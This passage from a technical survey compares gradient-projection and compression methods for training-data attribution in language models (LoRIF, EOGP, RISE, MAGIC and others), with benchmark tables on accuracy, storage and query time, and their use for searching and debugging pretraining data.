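This approximation is crude. On GPT-2, a single outer product captures only 30% to 38% of the squared length of the projected gradient. Li and colleagues still found that $c = 1$ usually made the best use of storage. Doubling the dimensions on both sides quadruples $k$ but only doubles the storage, and it improved LDS more than raising $c$ to 4, which quadruples the storage.

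The curvature matrix then becomes the obstacle. With 147,456 dimensions, it takes 87 GB in single precision for one layer. LoRIF instead computes the $r$ leading eigenvectors $v_j$ and eigenvalues $\mu_j$ of the projected curvature $\hat{F}$, using a randomised singular value decomposition of the stored gradients. The inverse is then approximately

$$(\hat{F}+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[I - \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}\,v_j v_j^{\top}\right].$$

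The score is a plain inner product minus a sum that removes most of the contribution from steep directions. Directions outside the leading $r$ remain in the score as if their curvature were zero. In the two-parameter model from the first section, keeping only the steeper direction gives examples A, B and C scores of 1, 4.5 and 10. The exact scores are 1, 2.5 and 5, which rank the examples in the same order.

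Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on GPT-2 with 232,585 training sequences. They calculated LDS from 100 subsets of the training data, retraining five models on each. The times below are for 487 queries.

| Method | LDS | Gradient store | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, large store | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF, $c = 32$ | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra, medium store | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
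| LoRIF, $c = 1$ | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
| LoGra, small store | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF, $c = 1$, smaller projection | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |
| EK-FAC, recomputing gradients | 0.394 | none | 20 hours |

LoRIF saves the most storage when the store is small, matching LoGra's accuracy with about a ninth of the space. With the largest stores, LoRIF is more accurate than LoGra but slower, and its store is only 11% smaller. Most of the lost accuracy comes from the low-rank storage. When Li and colleagues stored the largest projected gradients in full, LDS rose from 0.343 to 0.388, close to EK-FAC's, but the store grew to 2,298 GiB.

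Li and colleagues set LoGra's damping, $\lambda$, from the average of all the eigenvalues, and LoRIF's from the average of the leading ones, which is larger. LDS can depend heavily on damping, so this could have favoured LoRIF, but one of their ablations suggests that it did not. With the medium LoGra projection and no low-rank storage, LoRIF's curvature and damping gave an LDS of 0.208, slightly below LoGra's 0.214. LoRIF's advantage therefore probably comes from the larger projections it can use.

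For larger models, Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score, which measures how much one more training step on the highest-ranked examples raises the probability of the query's text. They searched 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million for Apertus-70B, using 1,000 queries for each model.

| Model and method | Tail-patch score | Gradient store | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
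| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 0.55% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, same projection | 0.50% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, larger projection | 0.99% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 0.18% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, small store | 0.26% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, large store | 0.39% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

For an OLMo layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, LoGra's setting keeps a 32 × 32 matrix, or 1,024 numbers. LoRIF projects to a larger 256 × 256 matrix but stores only 512 numbers.

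LoRIF saves disk space immediately, but its store takes slightly longer to build. For the larger OLMo projection, building took 72 hours, compared with 68 for LoGra, and LoRIF's faster queries make up the difference only after about 46 batches of 1,000. For the larger Apertus store, this takes about 295 batches.

Li and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves. One of these, FactGraSS, reached an LDS of 0.097 at 16.6 GiB. The researchers also tested LoRIF on a small task by removing 50 training examples one at a time and averaging over 50 random seeds. The rank correlation with the measured changes in loss was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra.

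### The best linear code for unknown queries

Heo and colleagues replace random directions with learned ones. Their method, eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection (EOGP), starts from a theorem about which $k$ numbers to store when future queries are unknown.

Let $t$ be a whitened training gradient and $q$ a whitened query gradient, so that the exact influence score is $q^{\top}t$. Any method that stores $k$ linear combinations of the training gradient's entries and estimates the score linearly from them gives $q^{\top}Rt$ for some matrix $R$ of rank at most $k$, with error $q^{\top}(I-R)t$. For each training example, Heo and colleagues take the query of length at most 1 that maximises this error, then average the squared errors over the training examples.

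The worst query points in the same direction as $(I-R)t$, so the error equals the length of that vector. The criterion therefore becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |(I-R)t_i|^2,$$

which is the mean squared error of reconstructing the whitened training gradients from $k$ numbers. By a classical theorem, principal component analysis (PCA) minimises it. One takes the average outer product of the whitened gradients, finds its $k$ leading eigenvectors and stores each gradient's coordinates along them. The remaining error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

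Random projection does very badly under this criterion. For a Gaussian $P$, the mean squared error is about $p/k$ times the average squared length of the whitened gradients, whereas storing nothing would give an error equal to that average. The error is so large because the criterion uses the worst query for a projection that is already fixed. Real queries do not depend on the random draw, and their typical error is only about $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the product of the query and gradient lengths. The theorem identifies the linear code with the smallest worst-case error, so experiments are needed to determine whether learned directions work better for ordinary queries.

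PCA averages over training examples, so it can discard a direction that only a few of them use, even if those few are the sources of a rare fact that someone later asks about.

### EOGP's two stages

PCA on full gradients is infeasible for a large model, so EOGP first reduces the dimension of each linear layer's gradient. It uses EK-FAC's directions, each of which pairs an activation eigenvector with an error eigenvector. EOGP keeps the 262,144 directions with the highest curvature, or one in 64 for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and whitens the gradient's coordinates along them. EOGP can choose these directions individually, whereas LoGra's PCA variant has to keep a rectangular block of pairings.

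The second stage applies PCA to these coordinates, which takes into account the correlations between directions that EK-FAC ignores. Heo and colleagues prove that the result reconstructs the whitened gradients, on average, at least as well as keeping the $k$ leading EK-FAC directions.

For OLMo 2, a family of open language models, the PCA was fitted on 10,000 conversations. A matrix of correlations between 262,144 coordinates would have 69 billion entries, so the software instead uses the 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of inner products between conversations, which gives the same components. With 10,000 conversations, PCA can learn at most 10,000 directions per layer, and the experiments used up to 8,192.

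In an ablation on the 7-billion-parameter model, scores from EOGP agreed better with uncompressed scores than those from the leading EK-FAC directions did at the same storage. This may help explain why LoGra's PCA variant did worse than random matrices on transformers, since its directions came from K-FAC with no correction from the gradients.

### Storing fewer bits per number

Quantisation saves space by storing each number less precisely, rather than by storing fewer numbers. *QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LESS, which selects fine-tuning data by comparing randomly projected gradients. After projection, QLESS divides each vector by a scale set by its largest absolute entry, rounds the results to integers of a few bits, and stores the integers with the scale. With 8-bit integers between −127 and 127, the vector (3, −2, 1) becomes (127, −85, 42). At four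 bits per number, a projected gradient takes about a quarter of the space it needs in half precision.

EOGP stores only the sign of each coordinate, which takes one bit, and one scale per layer, the average absolute value. For example, (3, −2, 1) becomes the signs (+, −, +) and the scale 2. The query's coordinates stay at full precision. A layer with 2,048 coordinates takes 258 bytes instead of 4,096, so the same space can hold almost 16 times as many coordinates. If the coordinates follow a bell curve, the signs and scale still capture about 64% of the squared length.

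One-bit storage worked much worse for some other methods. Heo and colleagues compared one-bit and half-precision scores on GPT-2 with the number of coordinates fixed. The table gives the median correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Method | 12 KB per example | 24 KB | 96 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOGP | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| LoRIF | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LoGra, random matrices | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
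| GraSS | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.21 |

Heo and colleagues suggest that whitening makes the coordinates more similar in size, so one shared scale fits them better. Another likely cause is that LoGra and GraSS apply the inverse curvature after projection, which can amplify rounding errors in flat directions. QLESS avoids this problem because LESS compares gradients without inverting a curvature matrix.

### EOGP's accuracy and its shared storage

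On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 KB per example had a higher LDS than LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF with 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, which uses 162 MB per gradient. Removing the training examples that EOGP ranked highest harmed the retrained model more than removing those chosen by the other compression methods.

For OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues measured only fidelity to EK-FAC. EOGP used less than 16 KB per example and was competitive with baselines that used over 100 times as much storage. Each query had 1,000 candidate training examples, and finding the top 20 among these is much easier than among millions.

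EOGP also whitens with EK-FAC, the reference in this test, which could give it an advantage. To check this on the 7-billion-parameter model, Heo and colleagues applied the same whitening to LoGra and GraSS before projection. EOGP still did much better. The whitened versions of LoGra and GraSS were generally less faithful than the originals, even though whitening before a random projection gives the right score on average. At these storage sizes, projection noise may matter more than the bias from correcting for curvature after projection.

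Heo and colleagues ran all the baselines. They wrote their own version of LoRIF and limited its curvature approximation to 256 directions, as Li and colleagues did for OLMo-3-7B. For GPT-2, however, Li and colleagues used 2,048 to 16,384 directions and a larger dataset. LoRIF is the only 2026 method in this section that another of these teams tested, but the test did not repeat the original GPT-2 comparison. EOGP's results, published in September 2026, come only from its developers.

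The per-example storage figures exclude the PCA matrices, which all examples share. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the matrix for each linear layer takes about 1 GB at 2,048 coordinates, and the 448 layers together take 481 GB. The compressed gradients take only 116 KB per example, so the matrices are larger than the gradient store until it holds about 4.2 million examples. With a million examples, total storage including the matrices is about 600 KB per example. For a store of 100 million examples, the matrices would add only about 4%. Reducing $k$ to 256 per layer cuts the matrices to 60 GB.

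The matrices also slow down small batches of queries, because the software has to load each one to project the queries. Scoring 100 queries against 1,000 stored examples took 60 seconds on an Nvidia B200 GPU. Building the store took 0.25 seconds per example, compared with 0.28 for LoGra, and fitting the PCA took another 18 minutes.

The EOGP-R variant replaces the PCA matrices with a subsampled randomised Hadamard transform, so it uses random projection within the learned EK-FAC subspace. This takes about 5 million operations for one gradient in one layer, instead of 540 million. Heo and colleagues intend it for larger stores and tested it with up to 32,768 coordinates per layer. Unlike PCA, it is not optimal for a given $k$, but its noise depends on the gradient's length within a subspace that already excludes the flattest directions.

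### Selecting parts of the model

A simpler alternative is to keep the gradients of a few well-chosen weight matrices and discard the rest. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared this with random projection on a 1.2-billion-parameter OLMo model with 113 weight matrices. They paraphrased 988 fine-tuning examples and tested whether each paraphrase's gradient was closer to the gradient of its original than to those of four similar examples. In a harder version of the test, the model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt.

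A greedy search added one weight matrix at a time, choosing whichever improved retrieval accuracy most.

| Gradient | Paraphrased text | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| Best greedy selection | 99.8% | about 36% |
| Chance | 20% | 20% |

The selected matrices also beat random projection, but the advantage is probably overstated, because the search used the same accuracy that the table reports and Hinterleitner and colleagues describe no held-out examples. In the paraphrase test, the advantage is about five examples out of 988.

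Random projection to a dimension equal to 1% of the parameter count reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly on the paraphrases, and on both tests it matched them better than selected components did. The projection was a poor guide where the full gradient was also poor. The finding therefore concerns which gradients suit this retrieval task, and provides little evidence about whether projection distorts them. Also, in the harder test, the original example may not be the one that most influenced the model's new answer.

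The comparison of computing time depends on the projection that Hinterleitner and colleagues chose. The greedy method took about 4 hours and the 1% projection about 158, but 1% of this model is 12 million numbers, far more than most gradient stores keep. They also used TRAK's projection code, which becomes slower as $k$ grows. Under 5% of the parameters can still mean tens of millions of numbers per example, so the selected matrices would need compression before anyone could store them for many examples. Selection and random projection could therefore be combined.

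### Sketching only the output layer

RISE (readout influence sketching estimator) makes the selection in advance and uses only the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into word predictions. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, chose this layer partly because both factors of its gradient are available without backpropagation. The activation comes from the forward pass, and the error vector is the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct token.

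The error vector has one entry per vocabulary item, but keeping only the entries for the 128 most likely tokens and the correct one preserves 99.6% of its squared length. RISE compresses the activation and the shortened error vector with separate CountSketches, scales each to unit length, multiplies them and sums the products over the text. It repeats this with a second error vector, the difference between the average embedding the model predicts and the embedding of the correct token. Words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so this second part can match paraphrases that share few words.

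RISE scores only loosely approximate full-gradient inner products. The method uses only the output layer, which Ran and colleagues estimate typically holds about 30% of a large model's squared gradient length. It also scales every token's error to unit length, which gives a well-predicted token as much weight as a badly predicted one, although the well-predicted token's true gradient is much smaller. EOGP instead leaves out the output layer, and neither paper compares the two methods.

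Ran and colleagues tested RISE and competing methods on three tasks with known labels for the relevant training texts. In one, 438 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger phrase "howdy!", and the task was to find them from the model's triggered outputs. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve for the ten highest- and ten lowest-ranked examples on Pythia-1B, where 1 is perfect. RapidIn compresses the full gradient with OPORP, Li and Li's random projection.

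| Method | Score | Store for 5,000 examples | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.985 | 61 MB | 0.018 s |
| TrackStar | 0.740 | 163 MB | 0.59 s |
| RapidIn | 0.120 | 1.6 GB | 8.0 s |

On the other two tasks with Pythia-6.9B, TrackStar was slightly better than RISE at separating financial from medical texts (0.925 to 0.909), and RapidIn was slightly better than RISE at separating high-quality text from junk (0.854 to 0.830). RISE still had the highest average across the three tasks. Its lead over RapidIn came from the trigger-phrase task, which suits a method based on word predictions. Its lead over TrackStar came partly from that task but more from the junk-text task, where TrackStar scored only 0.476. The labels also describe what a text contains, which need not match how much it influenced the model.

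Ran and colleagues also tried a larger and much harder search, in which they mixed the 5,000 examples with a million web documents and used OLMo-3-32B to look for texts containing the phrase. On average, 5.9% of RISE's top ten results contained it, compared with 3.0% for BM25.

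## Accuracy measured against retrained models

Finding out whether a training text changed a model requires training the model again without it, because a label such as a trigger phrase shows only what the text contains. Projected scores often predict the results of such retraining poorly, but projection may account for only part of the error. The scores also depend on an approximate curvature matrix and usually on gradients from only the final checkpoint. Two models trained on the same data also differ by chance, so even perfect scores would not match every retrained model.

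An experiment can isolate one of these errors by changing a single step and keeping the rest the same.

| Source of error | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | $k$, with $\lambda$ tuned again each time | Curvature method, checkpoint and retrained models |
| Approximate curvature | The curvature matrix or the method of inverting it | Checkpoint and uncompressed gradients |
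| Single checkpoint | The number of checkpoints | Curvature method and uncompressed gradients |
| Random variation in training | The number of models trained on each subset | Scores and subsets |

For language models, few published comparisons are this clean.

### Following an example through training

The influence score uses the gradients and curvature of the final model, although training used each example earlier, when the parameters were different. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* works out the effect of skipping one example at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps. If $\eta_s$ is the step size at step $s$ and $F_s$ the curvature of the loss on that step's batch, the query's loss rises by approximately

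$$\eta_t\; g_{\text{query}}^{\top}\Big[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_s F_s)\Big]\, g_{\text{train}},$$

with $g_{\text{train}}$ computed at step $t$ and $g_{\text{query}}$ at the end of training. Each factor shrinks the example's effect along directions in which a later batch curves the loss. An early text about quantum computing therefore loses much of its influence if many similar texts follow, and keeps more of it if it is nearly the only one.

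If the gradients and curvature stay constant and every step uses all $n$ examples, an example's effects over the steps form a geometric series. For a small enough step size, the sum approaches $\tfrac{1}{n}\,g_{\text{query}}^{\top}F^{-1}g_{\text{train}}$ as training gets longer. This is the influence score, apart from the damping and the factor $1/n$. Using a single checkpoint therefore amounts to assuming a long training run during which the gradients and curvature never change.

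*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this assumption by differentiating through the whole training run. It gives each training example a weight of 1 and computes how the model's output on a query would respond to a small change in each example's weight. The resulting gradient, called a metagradient, contains a score for every training example, and the sum of the scores in a set predicts the effect of removing that set. The method uses no curvature approximation or projection, but it requires saved intermediate states of the model and a separate backward pass through training for each query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the metagradients of many queries at once.

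SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes less computation. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the approximate curvature as constant within each one.

### The Bergson comparison

In their June 2026 paper on the Bergson library, Quirke and colleagues compared both methods with EK-FAC and TrackStar. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText with Ilyas and Engstrom's settings, except for the batch size and one optimiser constant. They used 50 test passages as queries and retrained the model 400 times on subsets of the data. TrackStar kept 1,024 projected numbers for each module (roughly, each weight matrix), while EK-FAC used uncompressed gradients. The 95% confidence intervals in the table reflect the limited number of retrained models.

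| Method | Where it computes gradients | LDS | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | Final model | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | Final model, then projects | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

Like the other methods, MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a set by adding up the effects of its members, and it extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight to its complete removal. MAGIC is still almost perfectly accurate, so these simplifications cause very little error in this experiment and don't explain the other methods' low scores. They should work best when each retraining leaves out only a small share of the data.

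SOURCE's LDS is about 0.6 lower than MAGIC's because SOURCE both approximates the curvature and ignores changes within each segment. Comparing SOURCE with EK-FAC comes closer to isolating the effect of using a single checkpoint. EK-FAC's LDS is 0.13 lower than SOURCE's, a difference well outside the confidence intervals.

TrackStar's LDS is another 0.073 lower, which Quirke and colleagues call consistent with its gradient compression. However, TrackStar also differs from EK-FAC in its curvature correction, which uses second moments and a mixed matrix, and in scaling every gradient to unit length.

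Unit normalisation could lower the LDS even without projection. Suppose one example's gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the query's gradient, and another's has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. If the query's gradient has length 1, the inner products are 1 and 0.5, so the first example matters more. After normalisation, the scores are 0.1 and 0.5, and a subset's total changes accordingly. (Normalising the query's gradient has no effect on LDS, because it multiplies all the scores for that query by the same number.)

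TrackStar's other corrections might equally raise the LDS and offset part of the loss from projection. The gap of 0.073 could therefore be larger or smaller than the loss from projection alone. A cleaner test would project EK-FAC's whitened gradients to 1,024 numbers per module and score them against the same 400 models. The published table doesn't include this test, though it would require no further retraining.

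### Tests of checkpoints and curvature on small models

The effect of using a single checkpoint seems to depend on how training ends. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove that differentiation through training converges to the influence score if the step sizes shrink suitably and the parameters settle at a local minimum. The proof excludes components in perfectly flat directions and needs further technical assumptions. In a test on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two kinds of prediction rose to about 90% late in training, and agreement was better with smaller steps. Language models usually stop training long before they reach a minimum, so this result gives little reason to rely on a single checkpoint for them.

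*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* reports much worse results for the single-checkpoint formula. Its experiments remove one handwritten digit at a time from the training set and retrain a small network with the same batch order. Influence functions had almost no correlation with the measured effects, even after ten epochs. The paper's method, data value embedding, approximates the product formula above and correlated highly with them. On a small convolutional network, the method's rank correlation was 0.818 when an image was removed from one epoch and 0.682 when it was removed from all epochs. An influence function gives the image the same score in both cases because the score does not depend on when training used the image.

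These findings are hard to reconcile fully. The digit network may have been further from a minimum, and poorly chosen damping could also have made the influence functions less accurate. The effect of checkpoint choice is harder to predict. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that scores from a later epoch can have a lower LDS than those from an earlier one, and that the best epoch for their digit network was a poor choice for ResNet-9. They did not determine why.

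The clearest evidence on curvature comes from the ASTRA experiments, which improved the LDS by inverting the curvature matrix more accurately while leaving the gradients uncompressed. On small networks, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that dropping the curvature between layers made no visible difference to the ordinary LDS compared with using the full Hessian. Most methods for large models make the same simplification, which may therefore do little harm.

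### Random variation between training runs

Models trained on identical data differ because training starts from random parameters and processes the examples in random order. This variation can be far larger than the effect of removing a single example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on the concrete data by predicting the effect of removing each example and then retraining with many random seeds. With one model per removed example, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. With hundreds of models per example, the correlation between the averages approached 90%. They conclude that leave-one-out tests are noisy but not broken.

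A short calculation gives the highest correlation that even perfect predictions could reach. Let $v$ be the variance between runs on the same data, divided by the variance of the true average effects across subsets. If the experimenter averages $m$ models per subset, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v/m}}.$$

| Models per subset | Limit when $v = 1$ | Limit when $v = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
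| 10 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.78 |
| 300 | 0.998 | 0.91 |

The last column resembles the leave-one-out experiment. Removing larger groups makes the task easier, because the effects of the groups differ more while the variation between runs stays about the same. If the effects of single examples are unrelated, removing 64 at a time instead of one lowers $v$ from 64 to 1. This helps explain why LDS, which typically removes a large share of the data, works when leave-one-out tests fail.

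The limit also makes projection errors harder to see. A method's measured correlation is roughly the limit times its correlation with the true averages. If projection lowered the true correlation from 0.50 to 0.40, the measured correlation would drop from 0.35 to 0.28 in an experiment with $v = 1$ and one model per subset. Comparing LDS values from different papers is therefore risky unless the experiments averaged over similar numbers of models per subset.

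Random variation probably has little effect on the Bergson table. Quirke and colleagues followed the setup of Ilyas and Engstrom, who predict how one specific model would have turned out, with no randomness between the original run and the retrained ones. An LDS of 0.983 would be hard to reach if the runs also varied randomly. This setup is a stricter test for the other methods because, as Ilyas and Engstrom point out, a method could predict the average behaviour of retrained models perfectly and still fail to predict a particular one. Uncompressed EK-FAC reached 0.394 in the LoRIF experiments on GPT-2, which averaged five models per subset, although the data and training also differed.

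LDS measures only the average effect of removing data. Some examples hardly change a model's average output but change how much the output varies from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets by their effect on the average and by their effect on the whole distribution of outputs. The two rankings shared only 47% of their top tenth on the concrete data and 54% on handwritten digits. These overlaps were measured on small networks, though they also applied their approach to vision transformers and diffusion models.

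### Experiments that vary the projection dimension

The GraSS experiments come closest to isolating the effect of projection on a language model, because the damping was tuned separately for each projection size, as a fair comparison requires. LoGra's LDS on GPT-2 nearly doubled as the projection size rose from 256 to 4,096 numbers per layer. This result is based on only 50 retrained models. With 50 models instead of 400, the Bergson table's interval of ±0.015 would widen to about ±0.04 for the same number of queries. The differences between projection sizes are more reliable than that suggests, since all sizes were tested against the same retrained models.

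In the LoRIF experiments, LoGra's LDS also more than doubled when its store grew sixteenfold. Projection therefore causes a substantial part of the error at the sizes people often use. Learned projections can lose less accuracy than random ones. On GPT-2, EOGP's learned directions came close to uncompressed K-FAC with 384 KB per example.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (December 2024) compared projected scores with each other rather than with retrained models. It trained GPT-2 on 5% of WikiText-103 and computed scores with 256, 1,024 and 2,304 dimensions per layer. Computing scores without projection was infeasible, so it measured their rank correlation with scores from 4,096 dimensions. Data value embedding had higher correlations than LoGra's influence functions, possibly because it multiplies by curvature matrices without inverting them, which avoids the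 distortion that inversion adds.

Since the reference scores also come from projected gradients, the ablation measures how stable the scores are as $k$ changes, which can understate or overstate their accuracy. Suppose scores from 1,024 dimensions correlate at 0.71 with the exact scores, scores from 4,096 dimensions correlate at 0.89, and their errors are independent. The two sets would then correlate at only 0.63 with each other, which makes the smaller projection look worse than it is. But correcting for curvature after projection can bias both sets in the same way, so that they agree well with each other even if both are wrong.

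In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used LESS with $k$ fixed at 8,192 to find toxic training examples and the sources of facts. They used LESS without projection to choose training data, because they reported that projection added computation and did not improve performance.

The closest DATE-LM comes to testing projection is comparing LESS with Grad-Sim, which ranks examples by the cosine similarity of their full gradients. The toxicity scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve for the version of the task without harmless look-alikes. The fact scores are the share of all relevant examples that appear in the top 50.

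| Model | Toxicity, Grad-Sim | Toxicity, LESS | Facts, Grad-Sim | Facts, LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.584 | 0.704 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.584 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.567 | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.491 |

LESS did better in four of the six comparisons, so projection to 8,192 dimensions did not consistently ruin the rankings. But LESS also corrects the gradients with the optimiser's second moments, which could have offset a loss from projection. The large drop on facts for Llama-3.1-8B could come from either the projection or the correction. Even there, LESS was slightly better at placing a relevant example at or near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.991 compared with 0.970. Both tasks use labels as the correct answer, so these scores do not measure how well either method predicts the results of retraining.

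### The largest models in retraining tests

The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 appears to be the largest language model with usable published LDS results for projected scores. Nautiyal tried Pythia-160M, but the retrained models were too noisy to rank the methods.

Simpler removal tests have been run on larger models. Park and colleagues removed the texts that TRAK ranked highest and fine-tuned mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters, again. In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS's projected scores flagged as most toxic and retrained a model, which then gave safer answers. Their toxicity experiments used models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The result shows that the 30 examples included harmful ones, but it gives little evidence about the accuracy of individual scores. Fine-tuning a model such as Llama-3.1-8B on data chosen with projected gradients also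 gives little evidence about individual scores.

Quirke and colleagues ran a removal test on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly from biology texts. They used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on a test of biosecurity knowledge. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. This comparison takes two retrained models instead of the hundreds that LDS requires, so it would be a practical way to test projected scores at this size. Each additional value of $k$ would require one more retrained model.

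## Use on language models: pretraining search, data selection and debugging

Researchers use projected gradients on language models mainly to search pretraining data for the sources of a prediction, choose fine-tuning data, and look for the cause of unwanted behaviour. Many of the results are disappointing, but the projection may not be the reason, since a search can also fail because of the influence score, a badly chosen query, or a test that counts the wrong texts as correct. The most informative experiments either remove the projection and keep everything else the same, or keep the projection and change something else.

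### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search all the pretraining data of their 8-billion-parameter model. The model trained for two epochs on the English part of C4, which has 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Earlier searches on models of this size covered only a small sample of the training data.

With $k = 65{,}536$, the gradient store took 87 TB, which matches four bytes per number, or about 260 KB per passage. Full gradients at half precision would have needed almost 6 million TB. Computing the gradients takes one pass through the corpus, roughly half the computation of the two-epoch training run.

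The queries were the 5,415 facts from the test of TrackStar's corrections, each written as a prompt and an answer, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". C4 has no labels for which passages state a given fact, so a second language model judged the retrieved passages. About one in eight of the 200 judgements checked by hand were wrong. The baselines, neither of which uses the model under study, were BM25, which matches keywords, and Gecko, a text-embedding model that matches meaning. The last column again gives the rise in the answer's probability after one more training step on a retrieved passage.

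| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | MRR | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| TrackStar without the whitening matrix | 39.3% | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| TrackStar without the whitening matrix or unit normalisation | 1.5% | 0.003 | 0.04% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages changed the prediction 2.5 times as much. The pattern was the same for the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. BM25 had an MRR of 0.592 and TrackStar 0.365, but training on BM25's sentences raised the probability by 0.41%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's. Even the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%. Two other prompt wordings gave similar results.

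The extra training step favours TrackStar, because gradient scores, as in TracIn, predict the effect of such a step. TrackStar also divides gradients by the same second moments that the optimiser uses for the step. The test therefore shows which passages would move the finished model now, and these may differ from the passages it learned the fact from. It still shows that a useful signal survived the projection. If noise had dominated the scores, the top ten of 365 million passages would have been close to a random draw, and training on them would have had almost no effect.

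Part of TrackStar's advantage comes from facts the model already knows. When a model predicts an answer confidently, a sentence stating that answer has a small gradient and teaches the model little more. In Chang and colleagues' results on the Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's sentences raised the probability 2.2 times as much as sentences that state the fact when the model already got the fact right (0.69% against 0.32%), but only 1.3 times as much when it got the fact wrong (1.42% against 1.10%). The gradients are small because they are taken at the end of training, and keeping more dimensions would not change that.

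### How much of the shortfall is due to projection

Projection makes TrackStar somewhat less accurate. Chang and colleagues varied $k$ for models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, both MRR and the rise in probability had begun to level off by $k = 65{,}536$. For the largest model, both measures were still increasing at that value, but memory limits kept them from testing higher ones. They suggest that facts need unusually many dimensions because the projected gradients have to distinguish a very large number of people and places.

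But the smaller models also had lower MRRs, even though a larger $k$ would have helped them less. The gap between TrackStar and BM25 must therefore come largely from something other than projection. MRR also rose during training, which suggests that better models rely more on passages that actually state a fact.

The retrieved passages suggest other causes. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the entities' names. Such partial matches can be real influences, because a passage that repeats "New York" makes the model more likely to answer "New York" to any question about a city. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam, and a model could reasonably guess "Dutch" from that.

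Other results were clearly wrong. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and films. Chang and colleagues often found long or repetitive passages among these failures, and suspect that many weak similarities within one passage add up to a high score. Projection noise could also push an unrelated passage to the top. For an ordinary dense projection with $k = 65{,}536$, the largest spurious cosine among 365 million unrelated passages would be about 0.02. Recomputing the full gradients of a few suspicious passages would take very little computation and show which explanation is right.

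The same search can help debug wrong answers. Chang and colleagues ran it on the model's 1,592 incorrect predictions. For 28.5% of them, the top ten results included a passage that supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For instance, the model said that Ricky Gervais works as an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". Partial matches were much more common, which suggests that the model was often guessing from names and other loose associations.

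### Removing the evidence and searching for it

A more direct way to test a search is to remove some of the data and check that the model no longer learns what it contained. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for four grammatical phenomena and for facts. They trained one model on the full data and another without the sentences containing the phenomenon or fact. They then kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and tested whether the projected scores found the removed sentences.

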